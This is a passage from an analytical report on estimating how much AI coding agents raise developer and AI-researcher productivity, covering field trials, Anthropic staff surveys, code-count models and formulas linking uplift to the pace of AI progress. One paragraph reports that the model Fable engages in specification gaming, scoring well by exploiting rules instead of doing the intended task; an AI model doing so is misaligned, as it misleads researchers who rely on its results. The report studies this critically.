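This check can't show what else changed in January. An engineer who started a large coding project that month would have had good reason both to try an agent and to merge more changes. Commits rose 23% among Docker adopters, so such timing could matter for an estimate of this size, although Docker may also have made them more productive.

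To account for differences between engineers, Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. This comparison doesn't account for differences between weeks, and engineers will use an agent more when they have a lot of code to write. The researchers treat the result as an association. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

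The 24% is close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found for autocomplete, but it is a gain on top of older tools. Both figures measure merged changes rather than finished products.

### A lasting limit or a delay

The gap between code and finished software could last if people remain essential to the later stages. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews, quality checks and legal compliance were always the real bottlenecks. It cites a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do. So even a company with some of the best coding agents still has bottlenecks. In AI research, computing power can be another.

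The gap could also be a delay while firms learn to use the tools and reorganise around them. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when American factories adopted industrial AI, productivity fell at first, especially in older businesses, and the gains came later. Software firms may need less time because they don't have to install machinery, but the company that ordered a doubling still took ten months to achieve it. Its gains were also larger in newer code (44%) than in projects begun before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant).

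Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, probably too soon to capture the full effect of agents at many firms. If finished work usually comes a year after the extra code, their result is weak evidence about the eventual gain.

Firms are already automating review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform. Whether this removes the bottleneck depends on how many faults the agents catch. A firm can always finish more software by checking it less, but the harm may not appear until months later.

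Some projects seem to be checking less of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but under 30% of those from "fleet operators", a group whose work was much more automated. Automation can't explain the whole difference, because their review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

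A delay probably explains much of the gap between the increase in code and the increase in finished software, and none of the four main studies followed developers' work beyond April 2026. The bottleneck has already moved once, since supervised agents raised releases by about twice as much as autocomplete did. Better models may take over more of the testing and review, but they won't necessarily give customers more time to try new software or help a company agree on what to build.

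A firm could test whether code review is the bottleneck by giving automated review to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then counting completed features and serious faults over the following year. If the teams with automated review finished more features without more faults, review had been slowing them down. If they merged more pull requests but finished no more features, the bottleneck would be somewhere else.

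## Trial designs that avoid long periods without AI

The better AI gets, the more output an employer loses when people work without it. If AI makes a researcher 1.2 times as productive, the employer loses about three days of the researcher's usual output over four weeks without it. If AI makes the researcher three times as productive, the employer loses about 13 days.

The control group also becomes less typical. METR's late-2025 trial lost developers who refused to give up AI, and those who still agree to work without it may be out of practice at programming by hand. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a hypothetical task that took an engineer 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20 hours without AI.

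If the task takes 5 hours with AI, the speed-up factor is 4 compared with engineers working without AI today and 1.6 compared with those working without it in 2024. The first figure measures how much a company would lose if AI disappeared tomorrow. The second is closer to what a forecaster needs to work out how much faster AI has made progress, but researchers can't measure it with a new control group.

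### Changing the control group

In February 2026, METR listed three experimental designs that might work better, along with surveys, usage data and tests of agents working alone.

One design is a short, intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't spend months doing half their work without AI might agree to a day of it, so METR expects this design to reduce selection. But a short trial makes it easier to put work off. A developer with a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without can leave it until the trial ends. People also have little time to learn a tool or reorganise their work around it, so the trial may miss gains that take months to appear.

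METR could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers with AI would have no reason to withhold tasks, and they could run several agents at once. Those without it might still avoid tasks they would hate to do by hand. METR expects more developers to refuse this kind of trial, since they risk losing AI for all their tasks instead of half.

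Randomising developers also requires many more people. Suppose their speeds typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65. Even if METR measured each person's speed perfectly during the trial, it would need roughly 156 developers to match the precision of its first trial, which had 16. It could use fewer if it also measured everyone's speed before the trial.

In a fixed-task trial, everyone does the same work, so participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI, and researchers can judge every result by the same standard. But the task may be unlike the participants' normal work, and AI may help more than it would on familiar work because they don't know the code. Researchers also have to compare different people, since nobody can do the same task afresh twice.

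*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a fixed-task study in which one group worked without AI. Participants tried to reproduce the results of research papers, either by hand or with GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The manual group could use documentation and forums, and added "-ai" to every Google search to block AI summaries. Attempts that took more than three hours counted as failures. This limit spares people from working for long periods without AI, but it also hides the size of large gains. If someone would have needed nine hours by hand, the researchers learn only that the task would have taken more than three.

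### The Stanford trial

Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University combined all three designs in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial they registered in August 2026. They randomised 6,806 employees of a large IT services firm in India and expected about 5,000 to attend the one-day experiment.

Participants had two 3.5-hour blocks, each with seven programming tasks that involved adding features to an internal document-management program. The firm had never published the program's code, so it could not have been in the AI models' training data. One group had no AI; another had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model; and a third had Copilot with Haiku and the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

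| Type of employee | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 307 | 614 | 616 |
| Developers | 542 | 1,084 | 1,087 |
| Non-coders | 0 | 1,279 | 1,277 |
| **Total** | **849** | **2,977** | **2,980** |

The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so being assigned to work without AI couldn't cause anyone to stay away. People could still give up during the day. A task with no submission scores zero, so if people without AI gave up more easily, their discouragement would increase AI's measured benefit.

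Hidden automated tests scored the code. Participants could submit as often as they liked, but saw only how many tests their code passed. In one block, each task came as a precise specification, while in the other, participants worked out the same requirements from an interview with someone non-technical. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the interviews. The interviews are a useful addition because the Copilot laboratory experiment left out this part of a programmer's job.

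The scores measure how much people finish correctly in a fixed time. If AI raises the average score from 0.4 to 0.6, people earn 50% more points, but they don't necessarily work 1.5 times as fast, because the remaining tasks may be harder. The scores also can't measure any further gain once people with the best models finish everything.

Bennett and colleagues also removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, which lowers the estimate by leaving out some of the work where AI saves the most time. They assumed that non-coders would score zero without AI, because they thought it would be unfair to make them try. Some might have scored a little, so this assumption can only make AI's benefit look larger. It doesn't affect the results for experts and developers.

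The registry entry contains no results yet. Bennett and colleagues planned to measure how the same AI models score on every task when working alone, so once the results appear, readers will be able to compare them with those scores.

### METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6

Researchers can compare two AI models, so that no one has to work without AI. In the pilot that METR published in November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a more capable Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data.

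Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. This is a speed-up factor of 1.8, or 45% less working time.

Comparing how long people take to reach the same running time can give a different estimate from comparing their finished scripts. Suppose the original script takes 60 minutes to run. People with the older model cut this to 20 minutes in a day. People with the newer model reach 20 minutes in half a day and 16 minutes by the end of the day. The newer model has doubled the speed of the work needed to reach 20 minutes, but the final script is only 1.25 times as fast. Programmers usually make the easy improvements first, so a large saving in working time can lead to a small difference in the result.

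The factor of 1.8 measures only active human time. If Fable 5 also ran unattended for longer, the full job may have sped up by less than that.

Differences in skill can also have a large effect in a trial of this kind. If the trial is small, a few unusually good engineers in one group could make its AI model look much better. In RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of seven research-engineering problems (Wijk et al., 2024), 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these attempts, 18% scored zero, while 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

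METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts. The pilot shows that the method can produce an estimate without a no-AI group, but the figure of 1.8 needs to be replicated on other tasks.

The pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. METR's result would be the same if Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task and Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast, or if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their normal speed and Fable 5 made them about 1.4 times as fast.

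### Multiplying gains from successive models

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong essay, proposes comparing people who use each new AI model with people who use the previous one. It suggests using about 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. Researchers could then try to multiply the results into a long-run series. If each of three new models made people 1.8 times as fast as the previous model did, the total speedup would be 1.8³, or about 5.8 times.

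For one task with a fixed finishing point, the multiplication works because the intermediate times cancel out:

(time with A / time with B) × (time with B / time with C) = time with A / time with C

Here A, B and C are successive models, and the same kinds of people use each one. If researchers also timed people working without AI just once, they could link the whole series to that measurement.

METR's method moves the finishing point, however. The target in the pilot was what people achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. If METR repeated it with a newer model, the target would be what people achieved in eight hours with Fable 5, which is harder to reach. The total then depends on the choice of target, as in this invented example:

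| Model | Hours to reach the first target | Hours to reach the harder target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 |

Model B is twice as fast as A at reaching the first target, and C is twice as fast as B at reaching the harder one. Multiplying these speed-ups gives 4, but C is 2.7 times as fast as A at reaching the first target and 10 times as fast at reaching the harder one. The speed-up depends on the target, and uplift differs between old and new tasks for a similar reason.

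Keeping the first target also becomes a problem if a future model can reach it after a person types instructions for five minutes. Active human time would then fall from 8 hours to 5 minutes, a factor of 96, and the trial would mostly measure what AI can do alone. *Cyborg evals* recommends choosing tasks with a wide range of possible scores, so that scores can keep rising as models improve, and comparing people using AI with AI working alone. If the two do equally well, the person is no longer contributing to that task.

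Errors also build up as comparisons are multiplied together. Suppose each comparison gives a factor of 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.5. Multiplying four independent results gives 10.5, with an interval from about 5.5 to 20. A bias repeated in every comparison is worse, because adding participants won't remove it. If each comparison measures 1.8 when the true gain is 1.5, the estimated total after four models is 10.5 but the true total is 5.1.

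*We need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that AI companies train new models on work that is valuable and easy to check, which is also the kind of work that suits these trials. Each new model may therefore improve more on the trial tasks than on the rest of people's work. The essay suggests that researchers might be able to measure this bias and correct for it, but they would need results from other kinds of work.

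Speeding up a training script is a clear example of easily checked work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar challenge, training an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. According to the title, Fable is also state of the art at *specification gaming*, which means scoring well by exploiting the rules instead of doing what the researchers wanted. Researchers who use speed tests should therefore at least check that the faster script still trains an equally good model.

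AI performance can be very different on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR (2026) had also warned in July that agents might solve "toy" problems in AI training without being able to improve leading companies' highly optimised methods. A gain of 1.8 on one script is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain across AI research.

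A study by Yining Hua of Harvard suggests that a better model may make little difference to how much code developers get merged. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8, but their merge rates barely changed. Hua also found no reliable rise in merged work after five model upgrades in 2026. Adopting a coding agent made a much larger difference.

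Hua's result is compatible with METR's, because Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, the interruption was short, and slow code review can hide a gain in programming speed. But Hua's result makes it risky to multiply gains on a fixed task and treat the total as growth in finished work.

Even if the gains on a task are real, they don't multiply across a whole job. If a researcher using the older model spends half of an eight-hour day optimising scripts, three successive 1.8-fold speedups would cut those four hours to about 40 minutes. If the other four hours stayed the same, the day's work would take 4.7 hours, an overall speedup of 1.7 times instead of 5.8.

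A safer series would use many tasks and replace some of them each time. Giving both the old and the new tasks to people using each pair of models would show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers would also need people to score the work that tests can't check. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge, calibrated on four earlier models, that badly overrated the work of two newer ones. A series that relied on such a judge could show progress that came partly from scoring errors.

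## Estimates of researcher uplift inside AI companies

Forecasters of AI progress want to know how much AI helps the people who build new AI models. Most trials have measured other programmers, such as freelancers, open-source developers and staff at ordinary firms, and the results may not apply to AI developers.

Staff at AI companies can use models that few people outside can. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, while its own staff were already using it for daily work. Many AI company staff also have far more practice with agents than the developers in METR's early-2025 trial, more than half of whom had never used Cursor. Both differences should make AI more useful inside the companies.

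Differences in the work could instead make the uplift smaller. Researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and discuss them with colleagues, and faster coding doesn't shorten any of that. They may know their own code very well, and AI slowed METR's developers most on familiar tasks.

AI companies also have a stake in these estimates, though the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A large gain could impress investors, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its latest figures. But a large gain could also suggest that a model has reached one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds.

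*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's own working time. The public evidence for Anthropic comes mainly from surveys of its staff and counts of the code they produce.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic publishes a *system card* describing the abilities and risks of each new model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had 18 technical staff spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and then estimate how much it raised their productivity. Most came from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included some from infrastructure and maintenance jobs.

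| Model | Staff surveyed | Reported gain | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Mythos Preview | About 130 research staff | About 4x | About 4x |

The surveys had so few respondents that removing the highest answer for Opus 4.6 would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. The median was 100% in both of the first two surveys, but the second group contained fewer heavy users, so the equal medians don't show that Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5.

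Anthropic's main question in both surveys was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 people first answered that Opus 4.6 already could, or probably could within three months. Several of them had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of their own uplift. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that following up only these people, when staff had been told the survey would help rule a safety threshold in or out, could make the model look less capable.

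For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff about their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance", and the geometric mean of their answers was on the order of 4x, according to the system card. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated about four times as much output. This is probably the same survey. The productivity survey was separate from Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 staff, and from another in which 18 people assessed Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses.

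The geometric mean of five answers is the fifth root of their product. If five people answer 2x, 2x, 2x, 8x and 16x, the geometric mean is 4x, although the median is 2x and the ordinary mean is 6x. The typical answer can therefore be much lower than a geometric mean of 4x, but the median reported by The Next Web suggests that this wasn't the case here.

The median productivity multiplier that staff reported for Mythos Preview was twice the one for Opus 4.6. Dividing the 4x mean for Mythos Preview by the 2.5x mean for Opus 4.6 gives a factor of only 1.6, but the 4x is a geometric mean and the 2.5x is an ordinary mean. An ordinary mean is never lower than the geometric mean of the same answers, so mixing the two can make the ratio too low. Both comparisons are rough, since the groups differed and the published descriptions of the earlier surveys don't say what staff were comparing Claude with.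 Someone who compared Opus 4.6 with the previous Claude would report a smaller gain than someone who compared it with no AI.

Anthropic has some evidence that first impressions of Mythos Preview were too favourable. In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff undervalued. When people estimate their gains, they may also forget the time they spent checking the model's work. In one session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and was still finding errors after twice asking it to check its facts.

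### What a true 4x would mean

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, responded to the system card in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained that Anthropic had not published the question or explained how far the company itself believed the answer. "Productivity uplift" could refer to at least four quantities:

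- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now (*serial labour acceleration*)
- how many times as many similar staff the company would need without AI (*parallel labour acceleration*)
- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI (*current work acceleration*)
- what fraction of the work AI does

Serial labour acceleration is the same as researcher uplift. A company would gain less from quadrupling its staff than from having everyone work four times as fast, because people have to coordinate and some tasks are hard to divide. Current work acceleration is a form of new-task uplift, so it counts all the time saved on Cadillac tasks.

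The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest measure of uplift to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. If people had written the other 20% by hand at their old speed and spent no time on Claude's share, they would have produced code five times as fast. But they also had to instruct Claude and check its work, and without Claude they might never have written some of that code.

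Greenblatt thinks a true serial acceleration of 4x is very unlikely. If he came to believe it, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. The forecast would shift mainly because AI that useful would have to be much closer to automating research than he thought, and only slightly because it would speed up progress.

His own guess was about 1.55x, and 1.75x for research engineering alone. He also thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He calls his guess imprecise and gives no measurements to support it, so it is useful as a second opinion but does not test the survey's result.

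Redwood Research proposes a better survey, preferably run by an outside organisation. Greenblatt would give most weight to employees who understand the definitions and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't typical of the staff. This would reduce confusion about the question, but those employees might share a view of AI that affects their answers. A careful survey could at least measure value separately from speed, as METR did in its wider survey of technical workers.

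### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports the lines of code merged per engineer per day at the company. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. According to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, Anthropic concedes that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

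Kwa used this figure in July to estimate researcher uplift. He divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumed that AI speeds up only the coding. His simplest model is a *Cobb-Douglas* production function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. In this model, researchers get the most done by keeping that share the same when coding becomes faster, so the amount of other work doesn't change. If code output rises by a factor of M, then:

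researcher uplift = M^β

If half the time is spent on coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The engineer who split the day between documents and pull requests followed the same rule.

Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very uncertain about it. The choice matters a great deal:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift |
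|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 |
| 33.3% | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 2.83 |
| 60% | 3.48 |

If researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, an eightfold rise in code can occur with an uplift below 2, even when every new line is as useful as the old ones.

### Coding as a substitute for other work

The Cobb-Douglas model fixes how well coding can replace other work. A more general formula lets this vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ:

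research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call this a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. A low σ means extra code is a poor substitute for other work. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way. Uplift, U, is then:

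U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Anthropic has published M, the rise in code output, but not g. The two differ because researchers can change how much time they spend coding. They are related by:

M = g × (new share of time spent coding / old share) = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For example, if σ is 2 and β is a half, the first formula simplifies to U = (g + 1)/2. Substituting this into the second formula with M = 8 gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.83 and U is 2.91. Researchers produce 4.83 times as much code per hour of coding and spend 83% of their time coding instead of 50%, so they produce eight times as much code in total.

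| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift barely changes with how well coding substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers must have become far faster at it to produce eight times as much code in less time. That frees a lot of time for other work, but the extra code adds little. If coding is a good substitute, the extra code is more valuable, but a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

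The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. For σ close to 1, the proportional change in uplift is approximately:

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4. When M is 8, the expression is only 0.08, so with β at a half, raising σ by 1 increases uplift by about 2%. The elasticity σ matters more at other levels of output. If code output had risen 20-fold, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts between 3.4 and 6.0. Kwa's method may therefore become less precise as Anthropic's code output grows.

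Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out very low elasticities. At σ = 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast, and he thinks the true speed-up is smaller. But Demirer and colleagues, studying public GitHub projects, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work of the next stage. At that value, Kwa's formulas would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The elasticity may be higher for researchers than for people releasing software. Or it may be low for them too, and Anthropic's staff may be writing more code than is useful.

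### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than it speeds up writing the code for a large training run. Kwa therefore made another version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumed that the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5) and that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. Together, the two kinds of coding still take half of the researcher's time.

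| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes code | Speed-up, high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the 50% row, low-stakes code grows about 12-fold and high-stakes code about fourfold. Total lines of code rise by a factor of 8, but their value rises by only about 6.2, which gives an uplift of 2.49 (the square root of 6.2). Kwa considers shares outside the table's range implausible, so this version gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. The cube root is a guess, and a smaller speed-up for high-stakes code would lower the result.

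### Wordy code, barely useful code and coding for fun

All of these estimates assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as a similar line from before 2025. If researchers spend half their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is below 2 when useful code has risen less than fourfold. The objections would therefore have to account for about half of the eightfold increase to bring the uplift below 2.

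Wordier code alone could do that. Kwa estimates that lines per task rose by a factor of 1.83 in METR's early-2025 trial. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, which gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08 in the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code. But the developers in that trial used much older AI models, and the confidence interval for the 1.83 estimate gives an uplift anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.6 in the Cobb-Douglas model.

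Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of 2. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when he thinks AI was already writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, and the newest models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them. This argument is reasonable, but Kwa points out that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated.

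Some of the code may work well but contribute little to research. Kwa's examples of these "Cadillac tasks" at METR include making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and reworking all of a project's statistics for one check. The CES model already allows for diminishing returns to extra code, but people may write more of such low-value code than it predicts.

Kwa suggests a minimum value for such code. If someone chooses to spend an hour using AI to produce 25 hours' worth of it, rather than writing core code by hand, they must think each hour's worth is at least 4% as valuable as an hour of core coding. If half of Anthropic's lines were worth only 4% as much as ordinary code, useful output would have risen 4.2-fold, for an uplift of about 2.0. If three-quarters were, useful output would have risen 2.2-fold, for an uplift of 1.5.

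People might also code more because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast and more fun, so researchers increase their coding from 50% to 80% of their time. They produce eight times as much code but only 40% as much other work. In the Cobb-Douglas model, their uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79, which is less than the √5, or 2.24, they would have achieved by keeping their old schedule. Kwa's formula would give 2.83. Knowing how much time they spend coding wouldn't reveal this overestimate, because a share of 80% could also mean that code is a good substitute for other work.

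The average may also hide large differences between people. The figure of 8 is total code divided by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months. If ten people used to write equal amounts, and nine now write twice as much while the tenth writes 62 times as much, the average increase is eightfold. But taking the square root for each person gives an uplift of 1.41 for the nine and 7.9 for the tenth, an average of 2.1 instead of 2.8. If the most prolific contributors work on products rather than research, the gain for researchers would be smaller still.

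Other omissions make the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks an uplift below 2 would require very large effects from wordiness, low-value code or wasted time.

Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind the early-2025 trial. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the Cobb-Douglas uplift about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which contributors the average covers. People outside Anthropic can't inspect the code, so their choice between an uplift of 1.6 and one of 2.5 depends mostly on how much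 of the code they think is useful.

### Comparing the surveys with the code counts

The eightfold figure is more recent than the surveys, so a fair comparison uses the code counts from the same periods. Kwa's simplest formula gives lower figures than the staff did:

| Period | Code per contributor | Uplift from code (square root) | Median uplift reported by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6 | 2x (Opus 4.5) |
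| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4 | About 4x (Mythos Preview) |

Both methods suggest that uplift rose substantially in a few months, though part of the rise in the survey answers could come from the change in who took part.

Staff may have overestimated their uplift, as the developers in METR's trial did. But the figures for early 2026 could also differ because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding, both before and after AI, and AI makes the coding 5.8 times as fast. The work they now do in a day would have taken 27.2 hours without AI, so new-task uplift is 3.4. The tasks that used to fill the day would now take about 4.7 hours, so old-task uplift is 1.7. Value uplift, which Kwa's formula estimates, is 2.4.

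A researcher who imagined doing this week's work by hand could therefore honestly answer 3.4x, which is fairly close to the survey's 4x. Under Greenblatt's definition of serial labour acceleration, the answer would be 2.4x. Anthropic could find out how much of the gap comes from the wording by asking the same staff both questions.

The two methods are also not fully independent, because staff can see how much more code they merge and may base their estimates partly on that. If much of the new code is wordy or barely useful, the survey and the code counts would both overstate uplift, and their rough agreement would be poor evidence that either is right.

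## From researcher uplift to the pace of AI progress

If an AI company made its researchers 2.5 times as productive, it might not develop better models 2.5 times as fast, because researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and the company's chips may already be in use.

Suppose the researchers design 100 experiments a month and the chips can run 100. If AI doubles the speed of everything the researchers do, they could design 200 experiments a month, but the chips could still run only 100. The researchers could use the extra time to choose the most promising 100, catch mistakes before a run starts, or find smaller tests that answer the same question. This would speed up progress, but probably by less than a factor of 2.

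### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough formula for the *overall research speed-up*, the factor by which AI raises the pace of a company's AI progress:

overall speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Kwa applied this formula to his own estimates for Anthropic. We hold computing power constant to isolate AI's contribution, so the second term is 1. Under Kwa's simplest model, the eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 2.83x, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5x.

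In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress, although its staff reported an uplift of about 4x. The formula removes most of the conflict between these figures, but a 4x uplift would still multiply the pace by 4^0.55, or 2.14, which is more than double. If the formula is about right, either the staff overestimated their uplift or they had a different quantity in mind. The formula's input is what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, which covers meetings and thinking as well as coding, so someone who mostly noticed their coding could easily give a higher number.

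The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and computing power for experiments as about equally important, which makes it 0.5. Other values change the answer considerably:

| Exponent on labour | Speed-up from 1.6x uplift | Speed-up from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 5.7x |
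| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.68 | 4.0x |
| 0.55 | 1.30 | 1.77 | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.07 | 2.7x |

Rush's cautious estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic was 1.6x. With that uplift and an exponent of 0.55, the disagreement between Rush and Kwa is the difference between a 1.30x and a 1.77x speed-up in AI progress.

A fixed exponent is also an assumption, and it implies that a large enough uplift could produce any speed-up, even with the same chips. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the speed-up has a limit. With the same weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (0.55/U + 0.45), where U is researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.83x then makes progress 1.55 times as fast, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 11x, and even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only 2.2 times as fast. The two formulas give similar results for small uplifts,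 so it is hard to tell from today's data which is better.

### Feedback from better models

Greenblatt's formula converts the uplift at a given moment into the speed-up at that moment. But better models can raise researcher uplift, which brings the next models sooner. In July 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models this feedback and examines whether it could make the acceleration self-sustaining.

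Cotra explains that each new improvement takes more work than the last, and that companies used to keep up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. For AI to speed up progress, it therefore has to speed up research by more than the harder problems slow it down.

For example, suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each later model needs twice as much research as the one before it:

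| Each model multiplies the pace of research by | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |

In the first row, every model helps researchers and progress still slows down. In the last row, progress accelerates without any further push.

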